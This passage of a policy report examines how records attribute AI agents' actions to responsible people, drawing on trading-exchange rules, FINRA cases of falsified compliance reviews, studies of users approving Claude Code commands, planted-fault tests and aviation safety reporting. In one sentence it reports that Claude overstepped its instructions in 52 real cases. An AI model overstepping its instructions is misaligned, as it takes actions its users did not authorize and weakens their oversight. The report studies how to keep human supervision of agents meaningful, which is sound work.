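The largest of these fines, $500,000 divided among the four exchanges, went to Grand International Futures, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2022). Grand let customers create their own operator IDs through a software vendor, and several people then traded under the same IDs. When CME investigated the trading, Grand could not identify who had used them. A clearing member, G.H. Financials, paid $150,000 for repeatedly failing to immediately identify traders in an omnibus account, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action*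 (2024). Both firms settled, and CME only had to show that they could not identify the customers, without proving that any customer had manipulated a market.

### Naming the algorithm

Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities trading, investment firms report their transactions to national regulators. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which sets out the contents of the reports, has one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision within the firm and another for the person or algorithm that determined how to execute the transaction. The firm fills in the first field only when it trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money, since otherwise the client made the decision.

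If several people made a decision together, the firm must name the one with primary responsibility, using criteria it set beforehand. This prevents the firm from choosing whom to blame after something has gone wrong. Each algorithm needs a code that the firm uses consistently and never gives to another algorithm, so that a regulator that discovers a faulty algorithm can find its other trades.

However, a regulator cannot fine an algorithm, so if the report lists only the algorithm's code, the regulator has to ask the firm who was in charge of it. In a CME message, the operator ID identifies the person monitoring the trading, but not necessarily which of several programs produced the order. An AI agent's log would need to identify both the program that acted and the person responsible for it.

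### Why attribution breaks down with AI agents

The simplest way to give an agent access to a system is to let it use a person's login. If the agent in the earlier example signs in to the shop as the office manager to order printer toner, the shop will record the manager as the buyer, whether or not the manager approved the purchase. This is the same problem as a borrowed operator ID, except that the manager may have had no other practical way to use the agent.

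A manual-or-automated flag helps only if someone sets it correctly. Some agents operate a computer by moving the cursor and clicking, as a person would. CME's definition of manual entry requires an individual, so an order entered this way should presumably count as automated, but the clicks may not reveal that. An order that an agent prepares and a trader submits with one click is harder to classify. A more useful record would show separately who proposed an action, who approved it and who carried it out.

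Instead of personal logins, companies often use a service account, which belongs to a piece of software. If five agents share one service account, the log shows that one of them made a payment but not which. The company can fix this fairly easily by giving each agent its own account, but it still needs a record of who was responsible for each agent at the time, as CME requires for each shift.

Agents that start other agents lengthen the chain between an action and the person accountable for it. Suppose the toner agent starts a second agent to compare prices, which starts a third to negotiate with a seller, and the third agrees to a two-year contract. The seller's records may identify only the third agent. To trace the contract back to the office manager, an investigator needs a record of every handover, much as the CAT needs both of Broker B's connections to link an exchange's trade to Broker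 A's customer.

An unbroken chain of records may still lead to someone who could not have supervised the action. If one reviewer is responsible for 300 agents, every agent's log will correctly contain that reviewer's name. CME does not limit the number of automated systems per person, as long as the person can monitor them effectively. This rule is reasonable for simple programs that rarely need attention, but the regulator has to decide what "effectively" means.

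### Agent identifiers and signed delegation

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei, Huang et al., 2025) proposes giving agents identifiers and binding them to the legal identity of a person or company. Thousands of customers may use the same model, so an identifier should distinguish the particular agent that acted rather than only name its model. It should also let an investigator find the agent's version and deployer.

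An identifier shows which agent acted but not whether it had permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a signed delegation. The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, standards that let people sign in to services and give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. One digital credential identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a third records that the person has authorized the agent to act within certain limits.

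For the toner purchase, the delegation might contain:

- the office manager's identity and the agent's identifier
- the permitted task, which is to buy toner for one model of printer
- a spending limit of $200
- an expiry time of 5:00 p.m. that day
- a rule on whether the agent may delegate the task to other agents

The manager's device signs these terms with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and if someone changes $200 to $2,000, the check fails. A seller could refuse an order above the limit, and an investigator could later see what the manager had allowed.

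When an agent starts another agent, it can pass on a narrower delegation, such as permission to compare prices but not to pay. This is not always enough. If the toner agent starts two buyers and gives each the full $200 limit, they could spend $400 between them without either breaking its terms, so somebody has to keep a running total for the whole chain.

The signature can be trusted only as far as the manager controls the key. If the agent can use the manager's key freely, it can sign its own permission. A valid signature also does not show that the manager read the terms. Still, signed delegation would be much better than a shared login because it would at least separate the manager's actions from the agent's.

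Sellers, banks and employers would all need to accept compatible credentials, which is partly why the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken up the subject. In February 2026 its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The center proposed a project to show how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents, and asked for comments on problems such as delegating authority and tying an agent's actions to a human. The paper is not binding, but a self-regulatory body could require its members to follow any resulting standard.

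### Who authorized, who supervised and who answers

A signed delegation identifies the person who authorized the agent, but someone else may have been supervising when it acted, and a third party may have to pay for the damage. Suppose the office manager authorizes the toner agent and goes home, a colleague takes over as reviewer, and the agent then buys $180 of toner for the wrong printer. The company owes the seller the $180. If the manager had specified the wrong printer, the colleague may have had no reason to object.

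CME keeps these roles apart fairly well. The operator ID is tied to the person who is monitoring, while the clearing member is responsible for the accuracy of the IDs of those whose access it guarantees. CME's rules also make it an offence for any party to fail to supervise its "employees and agents" diligently. According to Mondaq's *CME Group Clarifies and Emphasizes the Duty to Supervise Trading on Its Markets*, this duty applies to people who trade on the exchange whether or not they are members. "Agents" presumably means people and firms acting for somebody else, not AI systems. But a company that has to supervise its traders would struggle to argue that it can ignore the software they use.

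### The risk of creating a scapegoat

A rule that every agent must have a named supervisor could make things worse. Madeleine Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), argues that when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on a human operator who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company that built it. A deployer could exploit this by putting a junior employee's name on 300 agents, which would satisfy the rule with little effort and give the deployer somebody to dismiss after an accident.

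This is a serious objection to recording only a name. But under the usual alternative, holding only the company responsible, individuals who ignored obvious warnings would face no consequences from the regulator, and the company might treat fines as a cost of doing business. Naming people can also protect them, because a reviewer whose shift ended at one o'clock can prove that somebody else was on duty at two.

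A better record would show whether the named reviewer could stop the agent, change its limits or refuse to take on more agents, and who decided how many agents the reviewer would have. If each of the 300 agents takes 20 actions an hour that need review, the reviewer has 0.6 seconds for each action. An investigator who sees that figure should spend less time on the reviewer and more on the manager who assigned the work.

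The deployer would write much of this record and could list powers that the reviewer would not dare to use, such as a stop button that the reviewer expects to be fired for pressing. An investigator can check the workload by counting the actions in the agents' own logs, much as CME could count the messages sent under one operator's ID in an hour. Powers are harder to verify, but a regulator can look for occasions when reviewers used them and find out what happened to those reviewers afterwards. If nobody has stopped an agent in a year of frequent errors, reviewers may not feel free to do so.

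## When a recorded sign-off does not show real supervision

Even a reviewer who is free to stop an agent may not look at what it does. Enforcement cases against brokerage firms show that reviewers can record an approval after doing very little work.

### Reviews that nobody carried out

Jose Centeno worked in the compliance department of Canaccord Genuity, a brokerage firm that traded thousands of off-exchange stocks, which are frequent targets of manipulation. Every day, he received five exception reports, lists of trades that software had flagged as possible violations. One listed possible wash sales, in which someone in effect trades with himself to make a stock look actively traded. Centeno was supposed to check every trade on every list.

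In FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024), Centeno was responsible for 3,063 reports between 2017 and 2021 and marked 979 of them as reviewed. He marked all 979 on just 60 days, and only two of those days were in 2020 and three in 2021. He often spent a few seconds on a report that listed hundreds or thousands of transactions. FINRA charged him with falsifying 383 reviews, suspended him for 12 months and fined him $10,000. He admitted the falsification but blamed poor training and supervision for his situation.

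The evidence came from the software that stored four of the five reports. It automatically recorded every login and click, and no user could change those entries. This protection did not prevent the false marks, which the software preserved like any other entry. FINRA could expose them because the software had also recorded when Centeno opened each report and how long he spent on it.

In March 2026 FINRA fined Canaccord $20 million, partly because more than three quarters of its daily surveillance reports had gone unreviewed for at least a year, and some for over five years. The two managers responsible could have discovered this much sooner, because most of the reports were on platforms that recorded whether and when somebody had reviewed them, but neither manager checked for over four years. A compliance officer invented evidence of reviews and gave it to FINRA. According to BNN Bloomberg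 (2026), Canaccord also received a record $80 million penalty, and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit said the firm had failed to file at least 160 reports of suspicious activity.

Marking a surveillance alert "closed" implies that an analyst looked into the trading and found no reason to go further. That was misleading at Velocity Clearing, where FINRA found that the firm had closed more than 147,000 alerts for spoofing, wash trading and other manipulation without any investigation. These were 98 percent of the alerts in question, and staff closed about a third of them on the day they appeared, sometimes thousands in one day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*. An analyst who closed 2,000 alerts in an eight-hour day would spend an average of about 14 seconds on each.

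Velocity then bought a new surveillance system, which generated about 15.2 million alerts. The firm closed nearly all of them without investigation too, and more than 5.2 million were still unreviewed in early 2025. At one minute per alert, reviewing them all would take 127 people a year. Velocity had too few staff, but it could not realistically have hired enough people to make that system work. It also needed written guidance on how to judge the flagged trades, which FINRA found it did not have, and a system that flagged fewer of them.

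### Reviews that could not have found the problem

A compliance officer can read every line of a report and still miss a violation because the report left it out. NYSE National's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver, and Consent*, a settlement that Goldman Sachs signed in January 2024, describes nine surveillance reports that omitted warrants and rights (which let the holder buy shares at a set price), units (which bundle several securities), and some off-exchange stocks. The report on possible wash trades excluded warrants until March 2021 and rights and units until April 2022.

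Anyone who saw a signed-off wash trade report could reasonably have believed that Goldman had checked all its trading for wash trades. The firm had no procedure for comparing the securities in its reports with those it traded, so it did not notice that the reports omitted some. It added some of the missing securities because of a FINRA investigation and others when it adopted new reports. It paid $8,500 to NYSE National and $512,500 in total to 14 self-regulators.

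A smaller firm, Ultima Global Markets, relied on daily reports from another firm to monitor its trading in low-priced securities. According to FINRA, the reports' default settings excluded all of that trading, at least 332 transactions worth about $27.5 million. This kind of failure can occur without anyone lying, because an empty report looks the same whether the trades raised no suspicion or were never checked.

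A reviewer who checks items one at a time can also miss a pattern across them. Oakwood Capital Securities manually reviewed each application to exchange one variable annuity (an investment sold by insurers) for another before approving it, but never looked at how often each salesperson recommended exchanges. FINRA found that the firm had missed one salesperson's pattern of moving customers from one annuity to another after a short time. An AI agent's reviewer could make the same mistake by approving twenty small payments to the same stranger because each looks harmless.

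A supervisor at Independence Capital read the documents and approved every sale of speculative bonds to nine customers, four of them elderly, who invested $443,000. FINRA found that he had not reasonably assessed whether the bonds suited these customers, particularly given how much of their money went into them. A log of opened files and reading times would have made him look diligent. An investigator had to compare what he approved with what he knew about the customers to discover the failure.

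That comparison is harder if the reviewer doesn't record reasons. Virtu Americas had controls that paused unusual orders until a reviewer confirmed the block or released the order into the market. The firm's procedures did not require reviewers to record why they released an order. An investigator could therefore learn that someone had overridden a warning, but not whether the decision was sensible or careless.

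### Affidavits and audit papers

The best-known mass signing took place outside the securities industry. In many US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home, and an employee usually swears in an affidavit that he has personal knowledge of the loan records. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month without checking most of their contents. That left roughly a minute for each, even if he did nothing else all day. No one could tell this from the affidavits. It came out because borrowers' lawyers questioned him under oath, and in 2010 GMAC and several large banks suspended foreclosures in many states.

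Most of the borrowers had probably fallen behind on their payments, so many of the affidavits may have been correct about the default. But a court could not use Stephan's signature to find the exceptions, because he would have signed those affidavits too.

Auditors also sign and date their working papers to show that they finished a check before giving an opinion on a company's accounts. The date matters because a mistake found after the opinion is published is found too late to change that opinion. In 2021 the US audit regulator fined Deloitte's Canadian firm $350,000 after some of its staff overrode the date supplied by the audit software and backdated their sign-offs. A time stamp from a server that the signer does not control would have been much harder to fake.

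### How much an approval tells an outsider

The value of an approval depends on how differently the reviewer treats sound and faulty actions. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(approve | sound) ÷ P(approve | faulty)

The strength of an approval as evidence depends on the probability that the reviewer approves a sound action, divided by the probability that he approves a faulty one. Multiplying the pre-review odds that an action is sound by this ratio gives the odds after an approval. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the approval carries no information.

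Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are faulty. The odds that any one of them is sound are 980 to 20, or 49 to 1. Two reviewers with the following invented results each approve 972 actions:

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound actions approved, out of 980 | 970 | 953 |
| Faulty actions approved, out of 20 | 2 | 19 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.9 | 1.02 |
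| Faulty share of approved actions | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Faulty share of refused actions | 64% | 4% |

An approval from the careful reviewer raises the odds from 49 to 1 to 485 to 1, while one from the careless reviewer raises them only to about 50 to 1, so the deployer learns almost nothing from the careless reviewer's approval. Yet both reviewers approve at the same rate, so their logs would contain the same number of approvals and refusals.

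A high approval rate therefore does not by itself show whether a reviewer was careful. A perfect reviewer would approve 98 percent of these actions, because 98 percent of them are sound. An investigator would learn more from the 28 refusals, because the careful reviewer refused 18 faulty actions and the careless reviewer refused only one. To find out how many faulty actions either reviewer missed, somebody would still have to check a sample of the approved actions or know in advance which actions are faulty.

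### Approving what an AI agent proposes

In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, asks the user before it runs a command that might change something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

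Both posts connect these figures with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many similar requests. That is plausible, but as the example above shows, careful users would also approve 97 percent of commands if nearly all of them were safe. Users do refuse some requests, since they reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task. They may reject a plan because it is easier to understand than a command, or because they want something different, but neither reason would show that they had missed a dangerous command.

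Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused six that it had allowed.

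These results and the 97 percent approval rate give a rough likelihood ratio. If nearly all ordinary requests are sound, users approve about 97 percent of sound commands. If they approve dangerous commands at the testers' rate of 86.4 percent, the ratio is 1.12. With the testers' approval rate late in their sessions, it would be 1.02, the same as for the careless reviewer in the table.

Real users may catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, because the testers were working on somebody else's project and had little to lose if a command deleted it. Fatigue may also not be the only reason for the fall from 17 to 5 percent, since people who received many requests may have differed from people who received few. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default. Even so, real users could catch dangerous commands at three times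 the testers' rate of 13.6 percent and still miss most of them.

In an earlier test, the automated checker missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic advised against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes systems. The evidence suggests the checker is better than a user who clicks through requests, but the experiment did not include reviewers who had time to investigate each request.

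Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between one user message and the next), compared with 5 percent for newer users.

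Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may be right, in which case a log with few approvals can come from a better supervisor than a log with many. However, the study did not measure whether the interruptions caught anything dangerous. Common reasons for interrupting included supplying missing technical information and stopping an agent that was slow or stuck. The people who stayed for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start.

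### When the work doubles and the reviewers do not

Users of Claude Code mostly supervise their own agent, but in a company other people usually review the resulting code as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can inspect before accepting them, rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026.

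The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level because it also had more developers. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews filled much of the gap, rising from about 19 to 84 percent.

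For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 after it. The number that received a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, the number that people approved without comment rose from about 50 to 146, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change. Almost all the extra work went into approvals without comment, which suggests that careful reviewing had reached its limit.

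A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read good code and had nothing to add. The automated reviewer may also have dealt with problems before a human looked. The study by He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that measure misses undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The study covers one company and did not test whether reviewers missed faults they would previously have caught.

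### Timing, workload and refusals

Investigators can learn more from how a reviewer worked than from the approval itself. The simplest measure is the time between an action appearing on the reviewer's screen and the reviewer's decision. A very short time is strong evidence that no real review took place, as it was in Centeno's case, because nobody can read a thousand transactions in five seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence of a real review, since the reviewer may have opened the report and then done something else.

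Review time is easy to fake once people know it is being measured. A reviewer can leave each item open for two minutes while doing something else, and a deployer can program the approval button to stay inactive for thirty seconds. The measure can also be unfair to an honest reviewer who read the proposal in an email and then approved it in one click. Comparing times across items helps, since a real reviewer should generally take longer over a complicated contract than over a box of toner. Someone who spends exactly two minutes on both is probably timing their approvals to satisfy the measure.

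Workload per hour, as in the earlier example of one reviewer with 300 agents, is harder to fake because an investigator can check it against outside records, such as bank records of the agents' payments. But a deployer could lower the apparent workload by listing reviewers who review nothing, or by grouping fifty actions into one request. It could also narrow the rules for what needs a review. Goldman did this by accident when its reports left out some kinds of securities, which meant fewer alerts to read. Workload figures therefore need to come with the number of actions that nobody reviewed.

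The share of actions that a reviewer refuses or edits can also be informative, especially if it suddenly changes. Canaccord's reviewers escalated only two cases of potentially suspicious trading in 2017 and one in 2018, which should have caused concern given the firm's large business in risky stocks. But a low share can also mean that the agent is good. Setting a target would make the measure unreliable, because reviewers who are expected to refuse 5 percent of actions will find 5 percent to refuse, perhaps by making trivial corrections. An investigator would need to read some of the refusals to see whether they mattered.

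### Planting known faults

The main difficulty is that nobody knows how many real faults a reviewer has missed. Seeded tests get around this by placing known faults among the actions awaiting review and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment was a seeded test with one fault per person, so it gave a good estimate for the group but almost no information about any one person.

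To judge one reviewer, a deployer needs to plant many more. Suppose a reviewer misses a proportion *m* of faults, and each one is an independent chance to fail. The probability of catching all of *n* planted faults is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *m* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted faults could still be missing up to about 10 percent of faults. Catching all 300 out of 300 lowers that limit to 1 percent. If the reviewer misses one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15 percent.

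A reviewer who handles 1,000 actions a day could meet 300 planted faults in 30 working days if one action in 100 were planted. At that rate, the same test would take longer than a career for someone who approves five contracts a week. Deployers could combine the results of several such reviewers, but a good average might hide a reviewer who approves everything.

The bound also applies only to faults like the planted ones. A deployer that wants good scores can plant obvious mistakes, such as a payment of $9 million for toner, or warn reviewers when a test is coming. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted items by their style. A reviewer who refuses every action will catch every fault, so the score means little without the share of sound actions the reviewer refused. Ideally, someone who gains nothing from a high score would choose the faults and keep them secret until the test is over.

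Airports have long used this method. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if he sees a threat, and the software then displays a message saying that it was a test. If he misses the threat, a message informs him of that. The tests give the airport a record of each screener's performance and give screeners practice at spotting things that almost never turn up in real bags.

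Planting faults matters because people are bad at finding rare things. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched simulated baggage for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in 100 did. Planted faults may therefore improve supervision as well as measure it, because the reviewer knows there is something to find. For the same reason, scores from a period with many planted faults will probably overstate how well reviewers do in a period with few.

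A checkpoint can also fail even when its screeners score well on planted images. In 2015 ABC News reported that US government investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests used real people and objects, and covered searches by hand as well as X-rays. An equivalent test for an AI agent would run a harmless but forbidden action through the whole process and check whether anybody stopped it, including after the reviewer had approved it.

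### Asking reviewers to explain

A reviewer can catch simple planted faults without understanding the work as a whole. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose that independent auditors choose a piece of AI research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it. Those people would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from an AI. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could.

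The proposal resembles the lawyer's questioning of Stephan about his signatures, which had looked fine until then. Because one person may not understand everything in a large project, it requires only that somebody on the team understands each important part. Nobody has to explain things about AI models that the whole industry does not yet understand.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". This is a slight overstatement, because a reviewer who cannot follow a program may still notice that it would delete the customer database. But such a reviewer would miss subtler faults, and the concern is reasonable given how quickly AI now produces code. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. The prospect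 of an interview might therefore improve even reviews that nobody audits.

Reviewers could prepare for these interviews by studying the work after the auditors had chosen it. The interview would then not show whether they had understood the work when they approved it. Giving them short notice would reduce this problem. Auditors could also ask why a reviewer made a particular decision and compare the answer with notes from the time. A reviewer who can explain the changes they asked for has given much better evidence of supervision than a long record of approvals would.

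## Using the same records to punish and to learn

A reviewer who approved an action without understanding it knows better than anyone how that happened, but is unlikely to admit it if they could lose their job. If a self-regulator punishes every fault it finds in its records, people will record less, report less, or write each entry with an investigator in mind, but if records never lead to penalties, members can ignore the rules.

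As an invented example, suppose that reviewers in an industry make 1,000 serious mistakes a year and the regulator discovers 50 of them by itself. It then promises not to punish people who report their own mistakes, and reviewers report 40 percent, or 400. The regulator would have discovered about 20 of those anyway, so it now knows of about 430 mistakes instead of 50 and gives up at most 20 penalties. But the promise could make reviewers careless, since anyone who reports every mistake is safe from punishment. US aviation has spent 50 years trying to get the reports without giving up the penalties that matter.

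### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning everyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

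The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. It expected to receive more reports if somebody else collected them, so NASA, the space agency, has done so since April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the procedure:

1. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with a strip that identifies the sender.
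2. NASA checks whether the account describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA forwards it to the authorities with the names included.
3. Otherwise, NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the sender without keeping a copy.
4. NASA deletes everything else that could identify the people involved.

The FAA has promised not to ask for these reports, but it may learn of the same mistake from another source, such as an air traffic controller. The pilot can then use the stamped strip to prove that they filed a report. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if:

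- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it

Because the finding itself counts as a violation, a pilot can use this waiver only about once every five years. "Inadvertent" also has a narrower meaning than "not deliberate". Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm article, describes a pilot who lost the waiver even though the conduct was not deliberate. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which both investigates accidents and hears pilots' appeals, upheld that result.

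### Committees that know the names

NASA does not keep names, so it cannot tell whether ten reports came from the same careless pilot. The FAA's other main program for employees, the Aviation Safety Action Program, does keep names. Employees report to their own company, and a committee made up of a manager, an employee representative and an FAA inspector reviews each report. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the committee can require training or counselling, which should not appear in the employee's personnel file. An employee who does not complete it loses the program's protection.

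The committee decides by consensus, meaning every member can accept the decision even if some would have preferred another. If the members cannot agree about a possible violation, the FAA's inspector decides whether to accept the report.

How much protection an employee loses depends on the conduct. If a report involves crime, substance abuse, controlled drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification, the FAA can use the whole report as evidence, and the company can use it for discipline. For other reckless or intentional violations, the FAA's enforcement staff receive only basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, and must build their own case. Employees therefore lose more protection for falsifying a report than for flying recklessly, probably because the committee cannot learn from false reports. The program can also exclude someone who repeats a mistake it has already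 tried to correct.

Protection does not stop the FAA from acting on evidence it obtained elsewhere, but usually there is none. In the first half of 2026, employees in charter and business aviation filed 760 reports, and 703 of these were the only source of information about the event, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026). The FAA could not have punished most of these people without their reports, so it gave up very little enforcement by protecting them.

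Protection is harder to justify when the authorities would have investigated anyway. In January 2006 a mechanic in El Paso, Texas, was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The pilots reported the accident within 24 hours, the committee accepted their report, and the pilots received letters of warning. The committee's FAA inspector had once flown for the pilots' airline, and later gave the airline confidential information about a complaint over the case.

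The U.S. Department of Transportation inspector general's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) argues that the program should not accept reports of accidents, and warns that some committees had treated it as an amnesty. The auditors wanted to know how many other accident reports the committees had accepted, but confidentiality rules kept them from seeing the airlines' data. The FAA's 2020 guidance still does not list accidents among its exclusions.

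### Flight data and cockpit recordings

Airlines also learn from mistakes that nobody reports. Under a voluntary flight data monitoring program, an aircraft may record more than 2,000 measurements, most of them once a second. Software then searches for events outside the airline's limits, such as a descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute on approach.

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) explains how airlines keep these records from being used to monitor individual pilots. Airlines remove details that could identify the crew. Only a "gatekeeper", normally a pilot from the union, can restore them, and only for a limited time. If the airline wants to ask a crew what happened, the gatekeeper has to agree and usually conducts the conversation.

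Under FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the agency may not use data from an approved program to punish the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also keeps the data from the public, with a similar exception. In one example it gives, data without names on unstable approaches at particular airports led to changes in checklists, pilot training and air traffic control procedures.

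Participation is high. In its 2026 filing *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program*, the FAA counts 57 operators with such programs and four awaiting approval. A wider data-sharing scheme, ASIAS, has grown from seven airlines in 2007 to over 220 operators, and the FAA says those contributing data fly 99 percent of US operations.

Cockpit voice recordings are more personal. In July 2017, an Air Canada jet landing at San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two aircraft before climbing away. By the time the airline realized how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) therefore extends the recording time on new aircraft from two hours to 25.

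The FAA cannot use these recordings to fine pilots or suspend their licences. The NTSB generally cannot publish them, and the U.S. Code's *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* restricts their use in lawsuits. Even so, 37 comments on the new rule raised privacy concerns. Some commenters predicted that crews would censor themselves and communicate less well, which could cause accidents. The FAA decided that the safety benefit was greater, but acknowledged that it cannot control how airlines use recordings once they get the recorders back, which leaves pilots less protected from their employers than from the regulator.

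### Whether protection works

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, NASA received about 400 reports a month at the start and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has received over 2.3 million in total and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. Protection probably contributed to this growth, as did more air traffic and online forms, but the rules on penalties have changed too little to explain most of it.

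A sudden change in Danish law provides better evidence. In 2001 Denmark protected pilots and air traffic controllers from penalties for most incidents they reported. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, who worked for Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, wrote that the company received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. However, the same law made it an offence not to report, so the threat of punishment may explain some of the increase.

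Some evidence also suggests that people stop reporting when protection seems to fail. The inspector general found that pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways had ended their programs after disputes about how the airlines treated pilots who reported. Delta's pilots left theirs for about two years. Many pilots regarded even extra training as a punishment. Leaving was a collective decision, so the unions may have had other reasons, such as gaining leverage in negotiations.

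Protection alone does not keep reports coming. The charter industry's total of 760 was down from 1,072 in the first half of 2025, according to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025). The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026) projected that reports from US Air Force transport crews would fall from 688 to 543 in a year. Flying may have become safer, or people may have become less willing to report. A regulator cannot tell which from the reports alone. One advantage of flight data is that aircraft record it regardless of what the crew chooses to say.

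Showing that the reports prevent accidents is even harder. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents its system has prevented. The inspector general also found the same problems, such as flying at the wrong altitude, in report after report, with the same proposed solutions. Those airlines apparently weren't learning much from the information they collected.

### Peer pressure in the nuclear industry

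The US nuclear industry goes further by running its own confidential inspectorate. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and every company that runs a US commercial reactor belongs to it. About every two years, INPO evaluates each plant with a team that includes staff from other plants. It grades the plants and discusses the results privately with the companies' chief executives. It cannot fine anyone, but the industry's mutual insurer considers its grades when setting premiums.

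Confidentiality lets plant staff be frank, and executives do not like to look bad in front of their peers. But peer pressure can be slow. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board much harder, and senior executives left. Private pressure seems to have worked best after a public regulator had acted.

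The public, including people who live near a plant, cannot check any of this, although the Commission's inspectors can read INPO's evaluations. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission could withhold safety reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The people who report can be protected with less secrecy than this. NASA publishes many of its reports without names, and people have searched that database over 420,000 times.

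### Credit for confession in finance

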